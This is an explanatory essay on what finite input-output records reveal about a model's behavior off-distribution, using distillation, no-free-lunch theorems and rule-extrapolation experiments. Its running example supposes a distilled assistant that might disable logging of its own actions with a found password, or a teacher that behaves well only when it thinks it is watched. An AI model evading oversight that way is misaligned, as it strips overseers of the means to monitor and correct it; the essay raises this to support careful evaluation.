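# What finite input-output data can show about a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs

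## What does it mean to infer a model's behavior from its inputs and outputs?

A machine learning model takes an input, such as a typed question, and returns an output, such as an answer. Most of what people know about how a particular model behaves comes from running it. An evaluator tries a finite set of inputs, records the outputs, and draws a conclusion about untested inputs. Each tested input and its output form an *input-output pair*. Many different rules for turning inputs into outputs fit any finite set of pairs, and rules that fit equally well can disagree about the next input. Drawing a conclusion about untested inputs therefore also requires an assumption about either the rule or the process that produced it. Researchers in statistics, learning theory and philosophy have all written about this problem. It also matters in practice because developers train new models to imitate older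 ones and then have to decide what the imitation has preserved.

### A teacher and its successor

Suppose a company runs an assistant that handles invoices and letters for other firms. The assistant is a language model, a system that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its architecture is the Transformer, which compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The company wants to replace it with a model of a different architecture, Mamba, which reads the text in order and updates a state of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The usual reason for converting an existing Transformer, as *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) explains, is that training such a model from scratch is expensive. So the engineers collect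 100,000 prompts, record the old model's answers, and train the new model to give the same ones. Training one model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*, is called *distillation*.

On fresh prompts from the same collection, the student answers almost exactly as the teacher does. A client then asks what the student would do if, halfway through a batch of invoices, it came across a password that would let it switch off the logging of its own actions. We assume the teacher would leave the password alone and tell a person. The question is whether the student would do the same, given that nothing like this occurs in the 100,000 prompts.

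The company can and should write out the scenario and run the student on it. That settles the matter only for one wording of one scenario. The client will then worry about other situations, and there are too many to write down.

In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) distilled a Transformer with one billion parameters into a Mamba-like student, using a public collection of web text. They evaluated the student on a set of standard tasks and by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86, and kept most of the task performance, with some gaps on tasks that depend on recalling earlier parts of the text. Perplexity and task scores are averages over familiar kinds of text, so they would barely change if the student behaved differently from the teacher in a very rare situation. *Quantifying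 Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations of distillation for checking whether the student retains the teacher's abilities but not whether it also acquires less visible properties, such as those that affect safety.

*Fidelity* is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs, and it is separate from competence. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish fidelity from generalization, meaning how well the student predicts unseen data from the same distribution. The new assistant could be excellent at bookkeeping even if its outputs matched the teacher's poorly.

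### The terms of the problem

A *function* assigns an output to every possible input. For a language model the input is a text and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Write *t* for the teacher's function and *s* for the student's; *t* has a value for the password scenario even if nobody ever types it in. The engineers hold only a record of *n* = 100,000 pairs,

D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)},

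where yᵢ is the teacher's answer to prompt xᵢ. If they stored the text of each answer and not the probabilities behind it, yᵢ is a single draw from those probabilities, and D gives *t* only in part even at the prompts it covers. The client wants to know whether s(x\*) is close to t(x\*) for an input x\* that does not appear in D.

The 100,000 prompts are a sample from the *training distribution*, which assigns a probability P(x) to each input x. Here, that distribution is the mix of invoices and letters in the company's logs. Its *support* is the set of inputs with non-zero probability, {x : P(x) > 0}. A reminder about a late payment is in the support, while an invoice in a script that no client uses may be outside it. An *off-distribution input*, such as the password scenario, is one that the distribution never produces, or produces so rarely that samples are unlikely to contain it.

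Whether an input is off-distribution depends on whether it is compared with the teacher's training data or the student's. The teacher may have trained on many texts about passwords and audit logs, which may have shaped how it handles those topics, while the student sees only the teacher's answers about invoices. Stanton and colleagues call the student's training data "distillation data" to avoid confusing the two.

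A *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that a learner or an evaluator treats as possible. The engineers' class might be every function that a Mamba network of the chosen size can compute as its weights (its adjustable numbers) vary. The client might use a much smaller class, such as only the functions that treat a stray password the way they treat a stray bank card number. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe many standard learning methods as taking in data and a hypothesis class, which represents a choice of bias. On that description, any guarantee about the method is relative to the class. Likewise, the client's conclusion is only as good as the reasons for ruling out the other functions.

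Several functions in the class may still fit the record equally well, and training ends with only one of them. *Inductive bias* is anything other than consistency with the examples that makes a learner choose one function over another. Gordon and desJardins take this standard definition from Tom Mitchell's 1980 work. If two settings of the student's weights reproduce all 100,000 answers but differ over the password, inductive bias determines which one the company gets. It can come from the architecture, the training procedure, or the starting weights. Moudgil and colleagues, for instance, replace only the attention component of each Transformer layer, the part that compares tokens, and set the new component's starting weights so that it imitates a simplified form of attention. A student made that way has a different inductive bias from a Mamba network that starts from random weights, even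 if both see the same prompts.

A property of a function is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Let φ be the property and H the hypothesis class. Then φ is identifiable from D within H if φ(h) = φ(h′) for every two functions h and h′ in H that fit D. The property can be the whole function or only its value at x\*. In the company's case, the reply to the password scenario is identifiable if every function in H that matches the 100,000 answers gives the same reply there. If H contains both the teacher and the student, this would answer the client's question, because both models fit D and would therefore have to agree at x\*.

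Changing the architecture makes the proviso harder to meet. A class that contains both a Transformer's function and a Mamba network's function has to be broader, and each added function is another that may fit the observed data but disagree with the others on unfamiliar inputs. However, the client does not need to know the whole function. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) recommend studying whether particular properties of a language model are identifiable, instead of every aspect of its distribution at once. The data can settle a question about one property even when they don't determine the whole distribution.

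The narrow question is usually about a *disposition*, meaning what a model would do in a given kind of situation, whether or not that situation has arisen. The teacher has a disposition to report stray passwords even if it never meets one. A disposition covers more than the function's value at a single input, because the same scenario can come in thousands of wordings, in different languages, and on the third invoice or the three-hundredth. *Imprinting* (2026) uses the word this way for a leaning toward avoiding harm or accepting it, which a student may pick up from its teacher along with the ability to do the task. Any score for such a leaning summarizes finitely many answers, so measuring the leaning still requires an inference from tested inputs to untested ones.

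### Function, weights and values

People who ask what a model "really" does may want to know the function it computes, its weights, or its values. Each of these is harder to establish from evidence than the one before.

The function on all inputs is the least demanding of them. Someone who knew *s* and *t* on every input could look up the answer to any question about behavior, including the client's. The obstacle is that D covers only a tiny part of all possible texts.

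The weights are harder to recover, since different weights can compute the same function. For example, renumbering the units in one layer of a network and moving their connections to match leaves every output unchanged. Reizinger and colleagues call this parameter non-identifiability and point out that it can matter in practice, because two models with the same function can behave differently after further training on the same new data. A client who plans to fine-tune the student on its own letters therefore has a reason to care about more than the student's present behavior. If the teacher and student have different architectures, some of the student's weights have no counterpart in the teacher, so we can only ask whether the two networks arrive at their outputs in a similar way, not whether their weights are equal.

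One can also try to infer the values that explain the behavior, meaning the goals or preferences that make the model act as it does. The teacher may have handled the password well because it gives weight to human oversight, because it habitually ignores anything that is not an invoice and mentions oddities, or because it is avoiding detection, in which case its conduct depends on a guess about who is watching. These explanations predict the same act here but different acts elsewhere, for example when the password is itself a line on an invoice, or when the text suggests that nobody will read the log. Having the weights would not settle which explanation is right. The function can be calculated from the weights, but they carry no labels for goals, so a reader would need some account of what it means for a network to have a value before using the weights as evidence for or against one.

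That ordering is open to dispute. Someone who thinks values are just dispositions will hold that the complete function already contains them, so once behavior is known everywhere, there is nothing more to identify. More prompts will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what values are. It matters less to the company than one might expect, since on either view the client needs to know the dispositions in situations outside D. The ordering also applies only to full identification. Evidence that falls far short of determining the function, let alone the weights, might still give decent support to a rough claim, such as that the student is generally averse to deceiving its users.

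### Too few samples, or too narrow a source

The password scenario can be missing from the record for two reasons. One is that it may be rare in the company's logs, occurring about once in ten million prompts. A random sample of 100,000 prompts then has roughly a one percent chance of containing it. Collecting thirty million prompts would raise the chance to about 95 percent, although one example may still be too few to teach the student anything.

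The engineers may instead have taken their prompts from logs that predate the assistant's access to files, when no password could have turned up. The scenario then lies outside the support of the source, so it would not appear in even thirty million prompts from those logs, let alone 100,000. The company needs a different source. Stanton and colleagues address both the amount of data and its source when they ask whether the student has seen "enough of the right input-teacher label pairs". They treat data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the inputs, as a way to widen the support.

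The company would expect to find no password scenarios in 100,000 prompts under either shortage, so it has to know how the prompts were produced to tell which one it has. The distinction is also not always sharp. If a language model writes the prompts, its output layer ordinarily gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking nothing lies outside the support, but a given scenario may be so improbable that no feasible sample would include it. Reizinger and colleagues call this ε-non-identifiability. A property of a distribution is ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution lacks the property even though its KL divergence from the first is at most a small number ε. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are the same.

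Philosophers call the client's question the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what reasoning could justify expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, pure logic cannot justify this expectation, because the opposite involves no contradiction, and an appeal to past success assumes the very thing in question. Nelson Goodman sharpened the puzzle in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". In the same way, a student could copy the teacher on every recorded prompt and depart from it elsewhere. It is hard to list all the possibilities for emeralds, but for a teacher and a student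 one can specify the inputs, the source of the prompts and the hypothesis class, and then work out how much the record leaves open.

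## Why do finitely many examples leave the rest of the function open?

When the inputs are few enough to list, we can count exactly how many functions fit a record. Suppose each input is ten bits and each output is yes or no. The bits might encode facts about an invoice, such as whether it is overdue and whether the sender is new, and the output might be whether an assistant reports it to a person. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A function can assign yes or no to each independently, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with 309 digits.

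### Counting the functions that fit

An evaluator records a model's yes-or-no outputs on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. This rules out every function that disagrees with the record on at least one input. The remaining functions all agree on the 1,000 recorded inputs but can have any combination of outputs on the other 24, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 of them. For any unrecorded input x\*, each remaining function that outputs yes at x\* can be paired with the one that outputs no there and matches it on every other input. Exactly half of the remaining functions, 8,388,608, therefore output yes at x\*.

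By this point the evaluator has seen nearly 98 percent of the inputs, but at each unseen input, half the remaining functions give one output and half give the other. Another example halves the number of remaining functions but leaves them evenly split at every input still unseen. After 1,023 examples, two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the last input. So if the hypothesis class contains every function, the examples never determine the output at an untested input.

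A pattern in the recorded outputs doesn't determine the other 24. Suppose all 1,000 recorded outputs follow the first bit of the input, yes for 1 and no for 0. The 16,777,216 remaining functions include one that follows the first bit everywhere and one that follows it on the recorded inputs but reverses it on the other 24. Counting these functions gives no reason to prefer the first-bit rule, though most people would bet on it. For any prediction of the 24 unseen outputs, one remaining function agrees with it on all 24, one disagrees on all 24, and 2,704,156 disagree on exactly 12. The average across all the remaining functions is 12 disagreements.

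The invoice company is in a much worse position than this evaluator. Its record contains 100,000 prompts, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

### Fitting a curve through the data

If the inputs are numbers, infinitely many functions fit. Suppose the record shows the output 0 at 0, 1 at 1 and 2 at 2. The line f(x) = x fits, but so does

g(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

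for every number c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 10 that term is c·10·9·8, so g(10) = 10 + 720c. To make the curve pass through any value v at 10, set c = (v − 10)/720.

The construction works for any finite set of observations. If f fits the data at x₁, …, xₙ, then so does f(x) + c·∏(x − xᵢ), where the product runs over all the recorded inputs. The product is non-zero at every other x, so we can choose c to give any value at any one untested input. For inputs 0, 1 and 2, the product at 10 is 720. A fourth observation, at 3, would change it to 5,040, but we could still choose c to give any value at 10.

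These alternatives are all smooth, so assuming that the function is smooth doesn't rule them out. They can also be very hard to detect near the data. With c = 0.01, the curve stays within 0.004 of the line everywhere between 0 and 2, but at 10 it reaches 17.2. An evaluator who tested thousands of points between 0 and 2, with measurements good to two decimal places, could easily miss the difference. Limiting the polynomial to degree two or less would rule out the alternatives, since three points determine such a polynomial, but the evaluator has to assume that limit because the data can't establish it.

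### Two no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory apply this kind of counting to learning algorithms. A learning algorithm, or *learner*, is here any rule that takes a sample of labeled inputs and returns a function. The *target* is the function that produced the labels.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, judges a learner by its *off-training-set error*, which is its error rate on inputs outside the training sample. He averages this error over all targets, weighted equally. For yes/no outputs, the average is 1/2 for every learner. This follows from the pairing argument, because half of the targets that fit the sample disagree with the learner's function at any given unseen input.

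The result covers both cross-validation and its opposite. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several learners on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the held-back part. In anti-cross-validation, the researcher keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert shows that the two procedures have the same average off-training-set error. He also shows that a low error on a large training sample does not make a low off-training-set error probable, even if the learner chooses from a class of functions with little variety.

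*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, gives a different theorem. If the sample size is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a task, meaning a target function and a distribution over inputs, on which the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The probability is over the random draw of the sample, and the error is over the whole distribution, including inputs the learner has already seen. Some other learner makes no errors on the same task, such as one that ignores the data and always returns the right target. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalizes the theorem for computer checking.

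The proof averages over targets, although the theorem's statement does not involve an average. It fixes 2m inputs, labels each by a fair coin toss, and draws both the m sample inputs and the test input uniformly from them. The sample covers at most half of the 2m inputs, so the test input is missing from it with probability at least 1/2. The sample gives no information about the label of a missing input, so the learner gets that label wrong half the time. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

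That figure is an average over all the labelings the coin flips could have produced. The learner can't do better than average on every labeling, so its expected error is 1/4 or more on at least one of them. That labeling is the target described in the theorem.

Because the expected error is at least 1/4, we can bound the probability of a large error. Let p be the probability that the learner's error on this target is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. If p were less than 1/7, this would be less than 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts the previous step. So p is at least 1/7.

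The ten-bit example shows how much the two theorems differ. A learner that memorizes 1,000 labeled inputs and guesses the labels of the other 24 makes 12 mistakes on average. Its off-training-set error is 12/24, or 50 percent, but its error over the whole domain is 12/1,024, or about 1.2 percent. The textbook theorem doesn't apply here, because 1,000 is more than half of 1,024. Wolpert's measure, off-training-set error, is more relevant to someone worried about unfamiliar inputs, such as the company's client.

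Wolpert's result depends on how one weights the targets. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls such results measure-relative, and calls results that don't depend on weights, like the textbook's, absolute. An absolute result avoids any argument about which weights are realistic, but the textbook's version shows only that each learner does badly on at least one task, which may never come up in practice.

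Belot collects stronger absolute results for learners that try to predict the next bit of an infinite sequence. A method succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The method and the bits up to that point together determine the rest of the sequence. There are only as many finite strings of bits as there are whole numbers, so each method succeeds on at most that many sequences. There are more infinite sequences than that, in the sense that no numbered list could contain them all. Every method also has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite bit, and so succeeds only where the original fails.

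### Is a preference for simple functions enough?

The usual objection to Wolpert's theorem is that nobody should give all functions equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that after a thousand years of blue skies, a uniform weighting makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. They propose giving simpler functions more weight, with a measure of simplicity based on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses would probably need one about a million bits long. The complexity of a function is roughly the length of the shortest program that turns the list of inputs into the list of outputs, and each extra bit halves the function's weight.

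With these weights, some learner beats 1/2 on average, though Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". They prove a stronger result for a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits the data. Suppose the target has complexity K and the learner sees the labels of m inputs, a small random selection from a very large domain. Then the learner's error rate on the remaining inputs is at most about 2K/m. For a target of 5,000 bits and a million labeled inputs, this bound is about one percent. No computer can run this learner exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, but ordinary compression programs can approximate it.

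Evidence also suggests that real data are simple in this sense. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, note that almost all strings are incompressible. At most about one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. But when they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including two standard image collections, they saved far more than 20 bits on most of the datasets. They could therefore reject the hypothesis that the labels are uniform random draws. They also prove that if labels are random, then almost certainly no classifier can do appreciably better than guessing unless its own description is long compared with the dataset. They use separate experiments to support their further claim that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity.

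This is a good reply to anyone who takes Wolpert's average as a description of the world, but it helps the company's client less, as one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples shows. The inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings, and the target returns the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0. The simplest function that fits always returns 0, and it is wrong on all eight unseen strings. If a coin toss decides which strings the learner sees, it will very probably find the target. (With so few inputs, the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, but they say this problem disappears in larger versions of the example.) A record of only invoices and letters resembles the eight strings that begin with 0 much more than it resembles the random selection. The bound of 2K/m requires labeled inputs from across the whole domain,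 and even then it limits only the average error, so all the mistakes could fall on the one kind of input that matters.

The prediction also depends on which kind of simplicity the learner prefers. Goldblum and colleagues fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the square of the degree. They found that a single such model did about as well as a low-degree polynomial on small samples and a high-degree one on large samples. We can apply a penalty of this type to the three points from earlier. We allow polynomials up to degree three, require an exact fit, and minimize the sum of k² times the squared coefficient of xᵏ. The exact fits are the curves x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), for which the penalty is 49c² + 4c + 1. This is smallest at c = −2/49, whereas the straight line has c = 0. The resulting curve stays within 0.016 of the line between 0 and 2, but its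 value at 10 is about −19.4. Choosing the lowest degree that fits would have given 10. Both rules are reasonable ways to prefer simple curves, and the data give no grounds for choosing between them.

Exceptions can be simple too. In the ten-bit case, a function that follows the first bit except at one arbitrary input needs about ten extra bits to name that input, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. But the company's client is worried about exceptions that follow a rule. "Report stray passwords unless nobody will read the log" is hardly longer than "report stray passwords", and the exception may apply to a great many inputs. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee that the behavior is safe or matches the teacher's.

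Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which a learner generalizes poorly from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails, and their argument is about the learning problems. A student could perform very well on invoices, as they would predict, and still behave differently from its teacher in the password scenario.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers the objection differently. He says he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and never meant to recommend it. Showing that the real distribution over problems is not uniform does not by itself establish which algorithm to use, since some non-uniform distributions favor one algorithm and others favor its rival. In his view, attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory (the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity) assume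 a particular distribution. Lattimore and Hutter accept that simplicity is a bias, but they defend it as a universal one that favors no style of structured problem over another. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the assumption of simplicity needs further defense.

### Guarantees relative to a chosen model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the dispute starts from a mistaken view of learning. Both theorems treat a learner as a rule that takes only data as input, but many standard methods also take a hypothesis class or some other model, which the user can change from one application to the next. One can ask whether such a method makes good use of the user's model, and often there is a proof that it does, but it makes little sense to ask whether the method works in general.

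Their main example is *empirical risk minimization*, which means choosing the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the sample. Suppose the class F contains |F| functions and the sample contains n independent draws from some distribution. Then the expected error of the chosen function, on new draws from the same distribution, exceeds that of the best function in F by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n).

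With a million functions and 100,000 examples, the excess is under one percentage point for every distribution. By the same mathematics, a user who picks the function with the most errors on the sample gets one that is close to the worst in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that calling the two procedures equally unjustified is misleading, and they say the same about cross-validation and anti-cross-validation.

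This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, which gives the two procedures the same average error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that under Wolpert's average, the best and the worst functions in the class are almost equally good. If a target is picked at random after any million functions on 40-bit inputs have been chosen, each of the million will almost certainly be right on half of the inputs, to within a few millionths. Minimizing errors still leads to the best function in the class, but that function is no better than guessing. The different ways of measuring error don't explain the apparent contradiction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result that for uniformly drawn 40-bit inputs and up to a million examples, the off-training-set error and the error over the whole domain differ on average by less than about one in a million.

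The guarantee therefore depends on whether the class contains a good function, which the proof does not address. It also requires the new inputs to come from the same distribution as the sample. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this requirement can be relaxed only a little. The password scenario does not meet it if the company's logs predate the assistant's access to files.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that neural networks raise a further problem. A large network can compute such a broad class of functions that the class hardly expresses an assumption. The training procedure then selects among the functions that fit the sample. The user has not chosen a model in any clear sense, so the assumption is hard to state, let alone defend.

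### What the data cannot supply

None of this shows that learning fails. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, criticizes people who cite Wolpert's paper to support the claim that no single model can be the best at everything. It takes the theorem to mean that one can't learn from data without making assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a slightly more specific claim, which needs no uniform average. They argue that every rule for drawing conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such rule does well.

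More data cannot give the company the missing assumption while some inputs remain untested. Data can refute an assumption. If someone claims that the output always matches the first bit, a single counterexample refutes the claim. But a record that agrees with the claim also agrees with every function that departs from it only at untested inputs. The company might argue that simple rules have usually held up in the past, but Hume's argument rules out this appeal to past success.

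However, the company can answer its client without first answering Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume was wrong to look for a single assumption behind all inductive reasoning. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can rest on different ones. If the record includes stray bank card numbers, for example, the client might accept the narrow assumption that the student treats a stray password the same way. Adding more invoices to the record won't establish this assumption. Any support for it would have to come from elsewhere, such as what the engineers know about how they built and trained the student.

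## Does more data from the same source close the gap?

More data from the company's logs improves one kind of guarantee. Suppose the engineers draw another *n* prompts at random from the logs, keep them out of training, and run both models on them. Two answers can differ in wording but not in substance, so the engineers also set a rule for what counts as a disagreement, such as one model reporting something to a person when the other does not. If they find no disagreements, they can put an upper limit on how often the two models disagree across all prompts from that source.

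### What a clean test establishes

Let r be the true disagreement rate. The probability that n independent prompts contain no disagreement is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ʳⁿ when r is small. This falls to 5 percent when rn = ln 20, or about 3. So if r were above 3/n, the chance of finding no disagreement would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call 3/n the upper limit on r at 95 percent confidence.

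For n = 100,000 the limit is 3 in 100,000. If the assistant handles 10 million prompts a day, that allows up to 300 disagreements a day. Testing on a million prompts would lower that to 30 a day. A single disagreement among the 100,000 would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the engineers test one finished student. Suppose they train twenty candidates, each with a true failure rate of 3 in 100,000 and each failing on different prompts, and keep any that passes. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. They would then need a fresh sample to test the one they kept.

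The limit also applies only to the average over all prompts. A random sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of missing a situation that occurs once in a million prompts. At 10 million prompts a day, the assistant would meet that situation about ten times a day. The student could answer wrongly every time and still have about a 90 percent chance of passing the test, if it matched the teacher on all other prompts. To limit the disagreement rate within that situation to 1 percent, the engineers would need 300 examples of it without a disagreement, which would require about 300 million random prompts. More data eventually closes the gap for rare situations, but the amount required grows as the situation becomes rarer.

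### Prompts that the source never produces

Now suppose the engineers had unlimited data and a student that fitted it perfectly. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next, so it is low when the model gives those tokens high probability. With unlimited data, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)],

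where p(x) is the probability of text x in the source and q(x) is its probability under the model. Texts with p(x) = 0 add nothing to the sum.

A language model also gives next-token probabilities after every prompt, including prompts that the source never produces. Reizinger and colleagues point out that the loss does not constrain its predictions after those prompts. Two models that differ only in how they complete them have the same loss on the training data and on any test data from the same source. The data determine the whole function only if the source gives every finite prompt a non-zero probability.

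They demonstrated this with an artificial language, aⁿbⁿ, which includes strings such as ab and aabb. Two rules define it: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the ordering rule, so no string in the language begins that way, but a model can still obey the counting rule by adding two b's.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small Transformer on every string in the language up to a length of 256, so there was no more data within that length to collect. Their test prompts were all 256 strings of eight a's and b's. Only five of them, such as aaaaaabb, can begin a string in the language. On the other 251, the model obeyed the counting rule 43.7 percent of the time, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds. Individual runs ranged from 34 to 63 percent.

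They then trained two further versions with an extra loss term on completions of impossible prompts. One version learned from completions in which the numbers of a's and b's differed by one, and the other from completions in which they were equal. The extra term covered only the completions, so the models did not learn to produce the impossible prompts themselves. The first version never followed the counting rule on the test prompts, and the second followed it 83 percent of the time. All three versions had about the same loss on held-out strings from the language.

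In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) repeated the ordinary training with several architectures, including Mamba and two recurrent networks (the LSTM and its recent extension, the xLSTM).

| Model | Experiment | Held-out loss | Counting rule obeyed on impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | Reizinger and colleagues | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
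| Transformer, trained on unequal completions | Reizinger and colleagues | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Transformer, trained on equal completions | Reizinger and colleagues | 0.0199 | 83% |
| Transformer | Mészáros and colleagues | 0.022 | 66% |
| LSTM | Mészáros and colleagues | 0.019 | 38% |
| Mamba | Mészáros and colleagues | 0.019 | 30% |
| xLSTM | Mészáros and colleagues | 0.019 | 44% |

The models' losses differ slightly, but models with lower loss did not consistently obey the rule more often on the impossible prompts. In the first experiment the model with the lowest loss obeyed it most often, but in the second the model with the highest loss did. Mészáros and colleagues report each model's lowest loss and highest accuracy, which may come from different points in training. This way of reporting may partly explain why their Transformer did better than the earlier one.

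How impressive these accuracies are depends on the baseline. Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero, the rate at which an untrained network obeys the rule. Mészáros and colleagues put it at 15 percent, the score of a model that picks every token at random. They also trained a simple linear model that always ends the string immediately, and it scored 27.5 percent because that share of the prompts already has equal numbers of a's and b's. Mamba's 30 percent is therefore only weak evidence that it learned to apply the counting rule outside the language.

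The two versions with extra training were given data that ordinary training would not supply. They show that the loss would not reveal a model that always breaks the rule, but they are not evidence that ordinary training could produce one. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports large differences among small networks without any such intervention. Either a counting rule or a nesting rule could solve the networks' training task, and the networks were tested on inputs where the two rules give different answers. About 24 percent of the Transformers followed the counting rule perfectly on those inputs, while a smaller cluster gave the nesting rule's answer about 90 percent of the time. Every LSTM was closer to the nesting rule.

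Changing a model's architecture can improve its results on unfamiliar inputs in ways that more data from the same source cannot. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) studied functions of yes/no inputs and tested Transformers on a kind of input left out of training. They found that a simple attention mask, which restricts the tokens the network can compare, was often enough for nearly perfect results.

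Even an ideal reasoner with unlimited data would face the same difficulty. *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method that no computer can run exactly, considers every computable explanation of the data and usually gives simpler ones more weight. When it predicts the next item in a sequence, its predictions converge to the true probabilities whatever positive weights it starts with. Mészáros and colleagues adapted the method to prompts that the source never produces, and found that this convergence no longer holds. In their example, an observer who has read many texts written by a language model is asked how the model would continue a prompt it would never produce. Several explanations fit everything the observer has read but disagree about this prompt, so the prediction depends on the starting weights, even if the observer has read infinitely many texts.

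Alice is in much the same position as the company's client, with Bob's model as the teacher. The rules of aⁿbⁿ do not define a correct continuation of abaa, so it is debatable whether obeying the counting rule there is right. But the teacher gives a definite response to the password scenario, so the student either matches it or does not.

### Prompts that the source almost never produces

A very small KL divergence still leaves room for large differences on rare prompts. A divergence of exactly zero would fix the whole function if every text had some probability, and arguably almost every text does, but no trained model reaches zero.

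Suppose password scenarios make up one in a million prompts. The teacher almost always reports the password, while the student gives that reply a probability of 1 in 22,000. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the KL divergence on these prompts is about 10 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Each prompt counts in proportion to its probability, so the scenario adds 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats to the total.

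That amount is easy to overlook. In the experiment by Moudgil and colleagues, the small perplexity gap between student and teacher corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.011 nats per token, about a thousand times larger than the contribution of 0.00001 nats to a whole reply. If the loss varies by about one nat from prompt to prompt, the engineers would need about ten billion prompts to estimate the average to within 0.00001 nats. But if they wrote out the scenario and read the student's answer, they would notice the difference almost at once.

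A small divergence guarantees good agreement on common prompts. If the divergence averaged over all prompts is ε, then the average on any group of prompts with combined probability q is at most ε/q. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up half of all prompts has an average divergence of at most 0.02 nats. For a group with probability one in a million, the limit is 10,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing.

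Cases like this are examples of ε-non-identifiability, introduced earlier. Reizinger and colleagues proved that it applies to *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", a model may complete a third name with that person's nationality. They started from an earlier mathematical model of text in which the most probable continuation is the right answer, given enough examples in the prompt. They constructed a second distribution over text that is almost the same as the first, but in which the most probable continuation is wrong.

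The second distribution differs from the first only on texts laid out as a list of n examples. On those, it gives the two most probable answers almost equal probabilities, with the wrong one slightly ahead. This contributes at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on those texts. Their total probability is at most cⁿ for some number c below 1, so the overall divergence is at most about 0.69cⁿ. If c were 0.5, a list of 20 examples would give a divergence of less than a millionth of a nat. More examples should make the task clearer, but they also make the prompt rarer, so the wrong answer affects the loss less.

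The proof shows only that such a distribution exists. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that even small Transformers learn in context without reaching the lowest possible loss, and they suggest that inductive biases explain this. They also leave open a question close to the company's, which is whether in-context learning would return in a Transformer trained to imitate another that had been trained not to learn in context.

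Mészáros and colleagues found a large difference even on prompts that do fit the training language. One of their other languages consists of b's followed by an even number of a's. On prompts from this language, the LSTM always produced an even number of a's, while the Transformer did so only 16 percent of the time. Their losses were 0.037 and 0.039. (The Transformer's results varied greatly from run to run.)

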